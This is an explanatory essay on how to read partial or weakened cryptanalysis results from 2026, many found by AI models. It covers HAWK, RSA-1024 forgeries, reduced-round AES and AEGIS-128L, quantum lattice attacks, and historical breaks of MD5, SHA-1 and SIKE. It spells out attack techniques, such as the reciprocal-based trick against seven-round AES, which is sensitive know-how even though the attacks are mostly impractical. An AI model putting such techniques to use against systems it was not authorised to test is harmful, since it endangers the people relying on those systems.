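Two other attacks on HAWK appeared at almost the same time. Hengyi Luo posted one to NIST's public forum and credited it to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, working with minimal human guidance. It uses a different mathematical approach and requires a search in 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, or 385 for HAWK-512, so it is weaker than Anthropic's. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) also reach 3n/4 + 1 in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. They compare this with Ducas's earlier bound of n + 1, but their paper appeared two days after Anthropic announced n/2 + 1, which shows why the entry for the best earlier result should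 always have a date.

Solving other toy instances reveals much less about the full scheme. McEliece is a public-key encryption system that hides an error-correcting code inside its public key. A research institute in Abu Dhabi set a series of McEliece challenges in 2023, and by the deadline in May 2024 the highest anyone had solved was number 83. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) reports solving number 252 in about six minutes on a laptop, with a method he found through experiments with AI.

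This jump is smaller than it looks because the number in a challenge's name is the exponent for a crude search that tries every possible hidden code, not for the best known attack. Number 129, which should be far easier by that measure, took Saarinen four and a half hours on a server. His method works well when one parameter of the code, the degree, is low. The challenges he solved have degrees from 9 to 11, while Classic McEliece, the version meant for real use, has degrees of 64 and above. These challenges differ from the full scheme in shape as well as size, whereas HAWK-256 differs from HAWK-512 only in size.

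### Older key lengths

RSA is a public-key system built on the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor the product can get the private key. A key's length is the number of bits in this product, and the usual minimum is now 2,048. NIST's guidance has long ruled out making new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, although it still allows people to verify old ones. Breaking a 1,024-bit key is now a weakened variant of the problem, but it used to be the full problem and still is for any system that never switched to longer keys.

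*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes two results on such keys that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026. In the first, two AI agents repeated an attack that another group had run in September, and reduced the computation needed to forge one signature from 1,380 core-years to 391. A core-year is one processor core working for a year. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, and the computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores. They used the same key and algorithm as the September group, so the two figures can be compared directly, and the comparison shows that the saving came mostly from better code and organisation, not from a new way to break RSA.

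The short key is only one of the things that made the attack easier. The attacker also forges a signature without learning the private key. Factoring the same key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years, so the weaker goal cuts the work more than a thousandfold. The attacker also needs a signing device that will process about four billion inputs of the attacker's choosing, which rules out a device that hashes each message itself. Many systems add fixed padding before signing, but in one common format the padding no longer hinders the attack once the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes.

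DeepMind's test was in one respect easier than the one it improved on. The September group attacked a real hardware security module, while the agents attacked a software imitation of a signing device and worked on a forgery whose answer was known in advance. DeepMind estimates that its method is about 1,600 times better than the earlier algorithm when the device signs short hashes such as SHA-256, but it has not run that version at realistic sizes. The 1,600 figure is a prediction, so it should not appear in the same column as the 391 core-years.

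DeepMind's other result concerns factoring many 1,024-bit keys together. The attacker first does shared preparation, which takes about as much work as factoring one key. Each key after that takes about a thirtieth of the usual work, so factoring a hundred keys would take roughly as much work as factoring four or five separately. Nobody has implemented this yet.

Neither result threatens current keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes keys of 2,048 bits and above as still secure. According to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026), the September method lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Both can be true because a key can lose some of its security margin and still be impractical to break.

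An attack with a stronger goal usually succeeds only on a shorter key. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt factoring software to run on graphics processors, then factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computing. This broke the key completely, whereas DeepMind produced a single forgery against a larger key. The two results fall short of breaking RSA-2048 in different ways, so neither is simply "closer" to it.

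### A stronger attacker and a weaker goal

Some results keep the problem at full size but change its rules. Meta's 2026 result on AEGIS-128L, a fast encryption scheme that also detects tampering, changes both the rules and the number of rounds. Before it encrypts anything, AEGIS-128L mixes the key with a nonce, a number that should never be used twice with the same key. The full scheme does this for ten rounds, and Meta's attack is on a version with four.

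Meta's attack is only a distinguisher, and it assumes that the attacker controls the nonce. In most real systems the sender picks the nonce, often by counting upwards, and an outsider can only observe it. Nonce control is a milder assumption than related keys, because the usual security definitions for such schemes let the attacker choose nonces as long as none repeats. It still belongs in the entry for the attacker's powers, since an engineer whose system generates its own nonces faces a weaker attacker than the one in the result.

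Whether a distinguisher matters can depend on what a scheme's designers assumed. Saarinen describes a 2026 distinguisher, an attack that can tell McEliece public keys from random ones. It does not directly threaten Classic McEliece, because that scheme's security proofs never assume that public keys look random. The paper also sketches a way to decrypt messages, but its authors had not run it from start to finish even on a toy instance, and Saarinen has found no convincing evidence for or against it. The goal for this paper should read "distinguisher", with decryption noted as a conjecture.

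### Very large sizes only

The last kind of weakening is the hardest to spot because nobody removes anything from the problem. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography on them faster. Two US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use these lattices. The new algorithm has a striking advantage over earlier attacks, but only at lattice sizes far larger than anyone uses.

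The size of a module lattice is measured by its degree n, the number of coefficients in each component, and its rank k, the number of components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers that reviews such claims, gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank is fixed, this becomes n^O(log n).

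With logarithms to base two, n^(log n) equals 2^((log n)^2). In earlier attacks the exponent grows in proportion to n, so doubling n doubles the exponent. In the new attack, doubling n only adds one to log n, so going from n = 256 to n = 512 raises the exponent from 64 to 81, or by about a quarter. Cryptographers call this growth quasi-polynomial. It eventually grows faster than any fixed power of n, but far more slowly than an exponential.

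Big-O notation in an exponent omits a constant that multiplies the exponent, and at practical sizes that constant can determine which attack is faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and a new one takes 2^(16(log n)^2), with logs in base 2. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 operations and the new one takes 2^1024. At n = 8,192, the new attack is faster, taking 2^2704 operations compared with 2^4096 for the old one, but both are far too slow to run.

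The real algorithm does worse at n = 256 than this invented one. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. Even with assumptions that favour the attacker, the estimate was far above 2^1000. Since (log n)^2 is only 64 at this size, the hidden multiplier must be well above 15, and part of it comes from the rank.

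ML-KEM keeps n at 256 in all its versions and raises the rank from two to three to four for higher security. Engineers can therefore use one fast routine for multiplying polynomials with 256 coefficients in every version. A polynomial of that length also has room for a 256-bit secret, with one bit per coefficient. ML-KEM happens to grow in the direction that does not help Anthropic's algorithm, because the speedup appears as n grows and a higher rank raises the exponent.

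A third standard, FN-DSA, uses larger degrees, 512 and 1,024. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, considers these also much too small for the attack. He notes that Anthropic's paper describes the attack as impractical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

The attacker in this result also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. CIRG points out that a much smaller one would break the older systems that ML-KEM replaces, so it advises organisations to keep switching. CIRG still takes the result seriously, because the algorithm exploits the structure that the standards depend on, and it expects improvements soon. Nobody yet knows whether those improvements will reduce the resources the attack needs at n = 256 or only at sizes that no one uses. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme,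 and none in quantum attacks on lattices without the extra structure.

### The results side by side

| Target | Weakening | Earlier result or baseline | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs, 2^86 work | Under 2^30 texts and under an hour |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions | Practical key recovery |
| HAWK-256 | Smaller parameters | 2^64 | 2^38, run to the end |
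| HAWK-512 | None | 2^150 gates | At most 2^108 gates, not run |
| HAWK-1024 | None | 2^288 gates | At most 2^182 gates, not run |
| RSA-1024, one forgery | Older key length, access to a signing device, no key recovery | 1,380 core-years | 391 core-years, run on a simulated device |
| RSA-1024, many keys | Older key length | Full cost for every key | About a thirtieth for each key after the preparation, not run |
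| AEGIS-128L | Four rounds, attacker controls the nonce, distinguisher only | Guessing, right half the time | Output told from random data |
| Module lattices | Advantage only at very large n, quantum computer required | Exponent proportional to n | n^O(log n) at fixed rank, above 2^1000 operations for ML-KEM-512 |

HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are the only unweakened targets in the table where the attack beats the earlier result. News of the attack often focused on HAWK-256, because that was the size Anthropic had broken, so a reader who knew only about that size could reasonably have grouped the attack with those on other toy instances.

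### What the toy instance revealed about HAWK

Work on a toy instance can produce a serious finding about the full scheme. It did with HAWK-256 because the argument behind the attack does not depend on the size of the instance. Straznickas and Weis prove that the attack works for every n that is a power of two and at least 4. They first ran their code on instances they generated with n equal to 16, 32, 64 and 128, which took 0.7 seconds, 1.4 seconds, 19 seconds and 8.6 minutes on one processor core. They then ran the same code on real HAWK-256 keys. These runs tested whether the steps work in practice, while the claim about HAWK-512 comes from the proof and the cost estimates.

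Tests at small sizes can also show that a claim fails to scale. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey, Ling and Mendelsohn proposed a different and far more serious attack on HAWK, one that would run in polynomial time. It relied on four unproved assumptions, which they said they had not tested. Saarinen built the attack with the help of AI models and tried it on tiny versions. It passed 17 of 2,467 trials with n = 8 and none of 51 with n = 16. A quantity that governs how many attempts the attack needs rose about 360-fold when n doubled. If the claim were right, the number of attempts should have risen only about eightfold. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions.

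The question to ask about a toy instance is whether the reasoning would change if the numbers were larger. For HAWK it would not, so its designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, a day after the announcement, even though no one had broken either of the sizes they had proposed for use. NIST now lists it as withdrawn.

The reason, according to the Hawk website, is that the attack roughly halves the block size an attacker needs, and simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would leave the scheme uncompetitive with other lattice schemes. After the attack, the heuristic security estimate for HAWK-1024 is 2^147, about what the designers had claimed for HAWK-512. Users who wanted the original security of HAWK-512 would have to accept public keys of 2,440 bytes instead of 1,024, and signatures of 1,221 bytes instead of 555. The larger signatures make HAWK less attractive, since small signatures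 were one of the main reasons to use it.

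## Checking a result that is too expensive to run

An attack is easiest to check when it can be run. A reviewer can pick a random key, give the attack only what an attacker would see, and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic did this with its attack on 13-round LEA. It is much more confident in that attack and the one on HAWK-256 because both run from start to finish. Fluri and colleagues' benchmark can grade many attacks automatically for the same reason.

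Some attacks also produce an exact witness, a concrete object that anyone can use to confirm the claim. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) gives pairs of messages that have the same fingerprint under hash functions built from shortened AES. One six-round pair took 308 seconds to find on a laptop, but checking it takes only two short encryptions. The reader still has to check what the attacker was allowed to choose. For that pair, the attacker also chose the hash function's starting value, which is normally fixed in advance.

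Claude's attack on seven-round AES-128 needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts and about 2^90 work, so nobody can run it to produce output that others could check. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that checking is now the bottleneck for results like this. In his experience, AI models are good at producing real results but much better at producing misleading ones that look real.

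### The 2013 attack

Claude started from a meet-in-the-middle attack that Derbez, Fouque and Jean published in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2013). The attacker first builds a huge table describing the cipher's four middle rounds. They then guess parts of the key, use those guesses to undo the one round before the middle and the two after it, and check whether the result matches the table.

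The table is possible because four rounds of AES leave some structure. An attacker can choose 256 inputs to the middle rounds that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value, and list one byte of each output. A random function could produce any of 2^2048 lists. Demirci and Selçuk showed in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes determine the whole list. Later researchers made the table smaller by considering only pairs of plaintexts whose differences follow a rare pattern through the cipher. With 2^105 chosen plaintexts, the 2013 attack needs a table of 2^88 entries.

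In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini explain where the attack's computational work comes from. The plaintexts come in 2^41 groups of 2^64, and each group contains about 2^127 pairs. The attacker keeps only pairs whose ciphertexts agree in 12 particular bytes out of 16. This leaves about 2^72 candidates across all groups, and on average one of them follows the pattern.

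For each candidate, the attacker needs nine bytes of key material. The pattern limits four of them to about 256 combinations and another four to about 256 more. It doesn't restrict the ninth, so the attacker has to try all 256 values. With 2^72 candidates, this makes 2^72 × 2^8 × 2^8 × 2^8 = 2^96 trials. Each trial takes about as much work as eight AES encryptions, so the total is equivalent to about 2^99 encryptions.

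### Removing the guess

Claude found a way to compare the data with the table without knowing the ninth byte. The method depends on the S-box, the fixed substitution that AES applies to each byte. The S-box takes the reciprocal of a byte in a number system with 256 elements, applies a linear map L, and adds a constant. Addition in this system is XOR, which compares two bytes bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so any byte XORed with itself is zero.

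Let a be the byte the attacker wants to compare with the table, and let k be the unknown key byte. For each of the 256 texts, the attacker can compute v = S(a) XOR k. The 2013 attack recovers a by trying every k. Claude's attack takes one text as a reference and XORs its v with every other text's v, which cancels k and the S-box's constant. Undoing L then leaves the XOR of two reciprocals.

Suppose a has the value s in the reference text and s XOR d in another text. The XOR of their reciprocals is d/(s^2 XOR s·d). Turning this fraction upside down gives

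g = s^2·d^-1 XOR s

The attacker can compute g from the ciphertexts, and the table is built from the values of d. The value g is a Möbius transformation of d, meaning a ratio of two linear expressions in d, so Nasr and Carlini call the method a Möbius bridge. If w is the reciprocal of d, the relation becomes g = s^2·w XOR s. This is affine, meaning it multiplies w by one constant and adds another. The attacker does not know s, but it is the same for all 255 comparisons, so the g values are the table's w values after a single unknown scaling and shift.

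A ratio of differences stays the same when every number is multiplied by the same factor and shifted by the same amount. With ordinary numbers, for example, multiplying 2, 5 and 11 by four and adding one gives 9, 21 and 45. The ratio (11 − 2)/(5 − 2) is 3, and so is (45 − 9)/(21 − 9), because subtraction removes the shift and division removes the scale. A fingerprint with this property lets the attacker search the table without guessing the key byte.

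The fingerprint also can't depend on the order of the values, because the attacker does not know which g belongs to which w. Claude's first version combines powers of the differences between every pair of values, then takes ratios. The final version uses the values to choose a scale and shift that put the collection into a standard form. Both sides arrive at the same form, and a match reveals s, which the attacker can use to work out the missing key byte.

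### Why the speedup is 200 to 800

The bridge cuts the number of trials by a factor of 256, from 2^96 to 2^88. The speedup also depends on how much work each trial takes. Nasr and Carlini use the convention that one AES encryption counts as 160 lookups in small tables.

| Version | Trials | Lookups per trial | Total work in encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 attack | 2^96 | 1,280 | 2^99 |
| Bridge, fingerprint computed directly | 2^88 | About 2^19 | 2^99.7 |
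| Bridge, with a faster way to combine values | 2^88 | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| Bridge, with all optimisations | 2^88 | 388 | 2^89.3 |

Computing the fingerprint directly takes so much work that the new attack is slower than the old one. The two optimised versions are about 194 and 844 times faster than the 2013 attack. Anthropic reports this speedup as 200 to 800 times.

Green questioned how real this speedup is, since nobody can run the attack. Nasr and Carlini partly answer him by timing the steps that the attack repeats and multiplying by the number of repetitions. This gives a speedup of about 360 over the 2013 attack as published. But some of Claude's optimisations would also help the 2013 attack. When both attacks use them, the speedup is about 115, which better measures what the bridge itself contributes.

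The exponent also depends on what counts as an encryption. The timed attack takes as long as 2^90.4 encryptions in ordinary software, or 2^95.5 using the AES instructions built into modern processors. The timings include computing a fingerprint but not fetching an entry from a table far too large for any machine to store.

### Why the data figures differ

Some sources list the 2013 attack as needing 2^97 chosen plaintexts instead of 2^105. Both figures are correct, because the attacker can trade data for memory. If the attacker builds about 2^8 tables, each for a different position of the pattern, each pair has more chances to match. The data then falls from 2^105 to 2^97, the memory rises from 2^90 to 2^98, and the time stays at 2^99. Derbez and colleagues mean this version when they write that data, time and memory are all below 2^100.

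The choice of version changes how large Claude's improvement looks. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster but still needs 2^105 plaintexts. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* estimates that transmitting that many blocks would take about 20 trillion years, even at a terabyte a second.

Nasr and Carlini therefore also give a version with similar data, time and memory requirements. The largest is 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the 2013 attack, an improvement of about 6.5-fold. Without one assumption about how often fingerprints match by chance, the improvement is about fourfold. These figures are more informative than 800 for a reviewer judging how much easier seven-round AES has become to attack overall.

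### What the researchers tested

Claude took about a week to find the attack. Two security researchers, who are not experts in cryptography, then spent nearly a month and several hundred hours gaining confidence that it was correct. They designed the numerical tests but asked a language model to run them, so the checking was not fully independent of AI.

By algebra, a correct guess should produce a match, except in a few special cases. AES treats the reciprocal of zero as zero, which breaks the relation for some texts. The attack computes two fingerprints to allow for this, but it still misses the key when s is zero, which happens about one time in 256.

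Showing that wrong guesses rarely match is harder. For one random key, Nasr and Carlini tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes. The correct value gave the right fingerprint, and every wrong value gave a fingerprint that differed from it in at least eight of 13 bytes.

They also generated three billion random collections and counted how often the beginnings of their fingerprints matched. This exposed a flaw in one form of Claude's first fingerprint. The seventh byte depended almost entirely on the first six, so the fingerprint carried about 85 bits of information instead of 96, too few for the attack. A test that stopped after six bytes would have missed most of the problem. The final fingerprint has no such flaw in its first seven bytes, but three billion samples are too few to test all 13.

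Next, the researchers ran the whole attack on a toy cipher with seven rounds and a 24-bit key to see whether the attack's steps work together. The table for this cipher has about 2^36 entries, so the attack is much slower than trying all 2^24 keys. In the larger of two runs, the attack recovered all 50 keys. It needed 64 times fewer table lookups than the 2013 method, as expected for a cipher whose "bytes" have six bits, and ran 18 to 20 times faster.

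On real seven-round AES-128, the researchers skipped two stages that required too much computation to run. They used the known key to choose the right pair of plaintexts and to build the table entry it should match, along with about 2^24 decoys. For each of 50 random keys, the attack had to pick the correct guess from among more than 16,000 wrong ones. It recovered all 50 keys with no false matches. This result is strong evidence that the new steps work on the real cipher, but the experiment did not test the search for the right pair or the full table.

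Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified one theorem in *An improved attack on 7-round AES*. The theorem is about false matches. It assumes that a wrong guess produces 255 uniformly random values, and shows that their complete fingerprint is very unlikely to match a stored one. With the attack's numbers, the expected total is 2^-23 false matches. The paper instead describes the Lean verification as a check of the core relation between g and d.

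However, the attack stores only 13 bytes of each fingerprint, so it should produce about 2^76 false matches, which a later step removes. The theorem is correct but concerns a different quantity. Nasr and Carlini point this out and write that their estimate of false matches rests on measurements, not the proof.

None of these tests proves that the full attack would work with the stated resources. That depends on wrong guesses behaving randomly across 2^88 trials and on right pairs occurring as often as the 2013 analysis predicts. Even then, the attack would succeed only about 63% of the time, because the data contains one right pair on average and sometimes contains none.

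Work by other cryptographers makes the central idea more credible, though it does not confirm Anthropic's figure of 2^89.3. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also use the reciprocal in the S-box to speed up the 2013 attack. Their method relies on the cross-ratio, a quantity computed from four values that stays the same when a Möbius transformation is applied to all four. They submitted their paper the day after Anthropic's announcement, so they probably developed the idea independently. Nasr and Carlini also thank six cryptographers, including Derbez and Jean from the 2013 team, for comments on a draft, but commenting on a draft does not mean endorsing it.

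### A ladder of evidence

Reviewers can use the same kinds of evidence for other results that are too expensive to run. The table starts with the most direct.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | The attack works on this target | The target or the rules may be easier than the claim suggests |
| Run on a toy instance | The steps work together | The attack may behave differently at full size |
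| Component tests | Each step behaves as predicted in the range tested | The steps may not fit together, or may fail outside that range |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement is true | The statement may not say what the researchers meant |
| Expert reading | A knowledgeable person found no error | Experts miss errors, especially in long calculations |

This order is only a guide. A machine-checked proof covering the whole attack, the resources it needs and its chance of success would be better evidence than a toy run. Nasr and Carlini think an automatic way to check attacks would have let them produce their paper about ten times faster. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) agrees that cryptographers should formalise their techniques, because too many papers invent their own notation for essentially the same method.

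Toy instances can distort comparisons even when the attack works, for example by understating how much an optimisation helps. On the toy cipher, the 2013 attack as published was only 1.1 times slower than a version with Claude's optimisations. On real AES, those optimisations make each trial about three times faster and each table entry about 40 times faster.

Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one. Green makes this point about Lean proofs of attacks, and a similar problem arises with software. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a company that uses formal verification. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. The companies disagree about what the proofs covered, but either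 way, a user who took "verified" to mean that the libraries had no vulnerabilities would have been wrong.

When an attack would take too much computation to run, expert reading is often the only evidence for it, and published figures can still be wrong. One earlier attack on seven-round AES-128 was published with a running time of 2^106.88, which other cryptographers later corrected to 2^113, about 70 times as long. Nasr and Carlini's paper seems to contain a smaller error. Its timing comparison gives the 2013 attack a table of 2^80 entries, but its description of the same version of that attack gives 2^88. Using the larger number would change the total by only a few per cent, in the new attack's favour. Aumasson expects language models to find more errors of this kind in published attacks and security proofs.

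### Designing the search to catch false claims

Researchers can also plan for errors before they have a result, as Meta did when it used AI models to study AEGIS-128L. According to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026), Meta's attack on the four-round version needs 65,536 encryptions, whereas the earlier attack, on two rounds, needed every permitted input. Running 65,536 encryptions is easy, but Meta still found that checking took the most effort, because the models produced errors as well as results.

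凤凰网's *Meta用AI测试加密算法* (2026) describes how Meta checked AI models' findings about a cipher. Meta first gave the models the full-strength cipher to see whether they would falsely report a break. It then had them study the weakened version and asked a different model to look for faults in their findings. That model overturned four claims. Finally, Meta had the remaining results rechecked in separate environments so that one check could not influence another.

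The full-strength run is a useful control because a model that claims to break a cipher nobody expects it to break is probably making things up. A run that reports no break is harder to interpret, because the model may have given up early. Claude, for example, at first treated AES as too well studied to be worth attacking. Adding a test on a cipher with a known weakness would help show whether the same models report a break when there is one.

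The first round of separate checks made the opposite error by rejecting a correct result, and it took two more rounds to correct this. Similarly, during the work on HAWK, one AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. A lab that discards everything a single checker rejects will lose some real discoveries, so a rejection, like a claim, needs a testable reason.

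*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) sets a stricter rule for AI agents, requiring an exact witness and a discriminating control for every result. A discriminating control is a comparison that can tell the claimed flaw apart from something that would happen anyway. For example, if a program claims to recover a secret key from ciphertexts, a reviewer could give it ciphertexts made with a different key. If the program still returns the original key, it must be getting that key from somewhere other than the ciphertexts.

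The agents generate and test ideas on their own, then return the witness, the control, their code and a record of the run. A researcher decides whether the result is a break, a lesser defect or a gap in what the scheme's designers covered. Using this method, Naskrecki found that eight published constructions fail at their stated parameters or claims. One witness is a pair of readable messages of equal length that have the same fingerprint under a signature scheme's hash function. Two other findings undermine an assumption or a security calculation without fully breaking a scheme. Naskrecki found no attack on three more targets.

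Several of the failures arose because a simulation or security calculation used a different data distribution from the one the designers claimed. The same mistake could affect tests of an attack. Nasr and Carlini's three billion random collections would be poor evidence if wrong guesses on real AES produced a different kind of collection, so their test of 2^32 guesses on the cipher itself matters.

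Naskrecki's rule works best when a small, checkable example can demonstrate a flaw. Nobody can provide such an example for the complete attack on seven-round AES, but the test with 50 known keys comes close for the steps it covers. The recovered keys serve as the examples, and the thousands of wrong guesses that the attack rejected serve as controls.

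## Estimating whether a partial attack will reach the full problem

The share of a cipher's rounds that an attack breaks is an unreliable guide to whether anyone will extend the attack to the full cipher. Forecasters often treat an attack on seven of ten rounds as 70% finished and expect the last three rounds to be broken eventually. For AES, that expectation has been wrong for more than a decade. Counting rounds also could not have predicted the complete break of the encryption scheme SIKE by two researchers in 2022, because SIKE has no rounds.

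### Security margins

Aumasson defines a cipher's security margin as the number of rounds in the full design minus the largest number known to be insecure. AES-128 has ten rounds, and the attacks that beat trying every key by more than a small factor reach at most seven, so its margin is three rounds, or 30% of the design. ChaCha, a cipher that protects much web traffic, has 20 rounds, and attacks reach seven, so its margin is 13 rounds, or 65%.

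These figures depend on which attacks count, so a margin means little unless the kind of attack is stated. One server can break AES-128 when it is reduced from ten rounds to six, so the margin against practical attacks is four rounds. Counting the biclique attack, which works on all ten rounds with slightly less work than trying every key, would make the margin zero. Counting distinguishers, some of which work on 12 rounds, would make it minus two.

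Counting rounds also treats every round as equally hard to break. Fluri and colleagues list the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES as taking about 2^16, 2^40 and 2^99 operations. The sixth round multiplies the work by 2^24 and the seventh by 2^59. If the eighth also multiplied it by 2^59, the attack would take 2^158 operations, far more than trying all 2^128 keys.

One reason is that AES spreads the influence of each key byte very quickly. To work out one byte of the cipher's internal state two rounds before the ciphertext, an attacker needs four bytes of the last round key and one byte of the round key before it. Going back three rounds requires all 16 bytes of the last round key, and guessing those is as much work as guessing the whole key. An attacker who can undo two rounds therefore can't extend the attack just by undoing a third.

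The three attack complexities don't lie on a single curve, though, because different teams reached them with different techniques. A new technique could change any of them. Fluri and colleagues also warn that security does not fall in proportion to the number of rounds, because many schemes become trivial to break below a certain number.

### Where attacks stalled

The table lists the running times of notable attacks on AES and ChaCha. The older figures come from Aumasson's paper and his 2020 slides on it.

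| Target | Earlier attacks | Latest attack |
|---|---|---|
| AES, 5 of 10 rounds | 2^45 (1998), 2^35 (2000), 2^21.5 (2018) | 2^16.5 (2019) |
| AES, 6 of 10 rounds | 2^72 (1998), 2^44 (2000) | 2^40 (2024) |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^99 (2013) | 2^89 (2026) |
| AES-128, all 10 rounds | None faster than trying every key | 2^126 (2011) |
| ChaCha, 7 of 20 rounds | 2^248 (2008), 2^238 (2016), 2^235 (2019) | 2^148 (2025) |

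Attacks on five rounds of AES became nearly 400 million times faster in 21 years, and attacks on six rounds became about four billion times faster in 26. Yet researchers had already attacked seven rounds of the versions with longer keys by 2000, and Claude's 2026 attack also reaches only seven. Someone who followed only the steady progress on five rounds would have learned almost nothing about the full cipher.

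Adding rounds makes ChaCha harder to attack even faster than it does AES. In 2016, attacking five rounds took 2^16 operations, six took 2^116 and seven took 2^238. Between 2008 and 2019, researchers kept refining one technique against seven rounds and cut the exponent by only 13. Then an attack that Fluri and colleagues credit to Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo cut it by another 87. Like its predecessors, this attack is impossible to run in practice, and it needs more data than they did, 2^127.7 compared with 2^96 in 2016. It still covers only seven rounds, and an attack that takes more operations reaches seven and a half. So eleven years of slow progress were a poor guide to how far the number of operations would fall, but the number of rounds attacked hardly changed.

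### Where attacks got through

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions once widely used for digital signatures. Their main weakness is to collisions, which are pairs of different messages with the same hash. A signature on one message in the pair is also valid for the other. The generic collision attack on an n-bit hash takes about 2^(n/2) operations, because 2^(n/2) messages form about 2^(n−1) pairs and each pair matches with probability 2^-n. That is about 2^64 for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1.

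Most of the dates and costs below come from Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*.

| Target | Date | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | Before 2004 | Weaknesses in an inner component | No full collision |
| MD5 | 2004 | First collisions | Run to the end |
| MD5 | 2008 | Forged certificate authority | Run to the end |
| SHA-1, 58 of 80 steps | 2005 | Collision attack | 2^33 |
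| SHA-1, all 80 steps | 2005 | Collision attack on paper | 2^69 |
| SHA-1, 64, 70, 73 and 75 steps | 2005 to 2013 | Collisions | 2^35, 2^44, 2^50.7 and 2^57.7 |
| SHA-1, all 80 steps | 2013 | Better attack on paper | 2^61 |
| SHA-1, all 80 steps | 2015 | Collision with a starting value of the attacker's choice | 2^57.5 |
| SHA-1, all 80 steps | 2017 | First real collision | 2^63.1 |

The early results on MD5 concerned its compression function, the routine that mixes each block of a message into a running value, and software companies kept using MD5 for over a decade after them. A team led by Xiaoyun Wang found real collisions in 2004. Other researchers later used a stronger type of collision to forge a certificate authority, which in principle let them impersonate any secure website. In 2012, investigators found that the Flame spyware had used an unpublished attack on MD5 to pass itself off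 as a Windows update. Some attackers can therefore do more than published attacks show.

SHA-1 took longer to break. In *SHA-1 Broken*, Schneier reported the 2005 attack and stressed that it worked on the full function. The attack still required too much computation to run, so other teams produced collisions for shortened versions. Extrapolating from these would have overestimated the work needed for the full function. Going from 73 to 75 steps multiplied the work by 2^7, and at that rate the full 80 steps would have taken about 2^75 operations. The 2013 attack took 2^61 because it used a new and better way to analyse the function.

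New ideas mattered in 2015 as well. In *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin found a collision across all 80 steps in only ten days on 64 graphics processors, but they chose the starting value, which the standard fixes. Karpman (2017), in *Recent advances on SHA-1 collision attacks*, points out that they did not get this result just by running their earlier 76-step attack with more computing power.

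The real collision in 2017 took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time, about four times the work estimated on paper. Graphics processors were less efficient than the estimate assumed, and the second half of the attack was harder than the literature suggested. At one stage, a set of equations with no solution threatened the whole project.

In 2012, Jesse Walker of Intel forecast how quickly the price of a SHA-1 collision would fall. It fell faster than he predicted, but his forecast was still useful because the method already existed and only its price had to change. Walker's estimate, which Schneier published in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, converted the best attack into server time and assumed that computers would double in speed every 18 months. He put the price at $2.77 million in 2012, $700,000 by 2015 and $173,000 by 2018, and concluded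 that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and a university project by 2021. In 2015, researchers put the price at $75,000 to $120,000 using rented graphics processors, which Walker had said he was leaving out.

### How SIKE fell

SIKE was a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its secret was an isogeny, a kind of map between two elliptic curves. According to *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), the best general attack on the underlying protocol took about p^(1/4) steps, where p is a public prime. In SIKEp434, the smallest version submitted to NIST, p has 434 bits, so the attack would have taken about 2^108 steps.

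NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, a post by the forum user Doge Protocol (2022), *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, alerted NIST's mailing list to a paper by Castryck and Decru, whose program had recovered a SIKEp434 key in about 62 minutes on one processor core. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about two, eight and 20 hours for the larger versions. The largest version took about 20 times as long to break as the smallest, whereas under the old formula it should have taken 2^79 times as much work.

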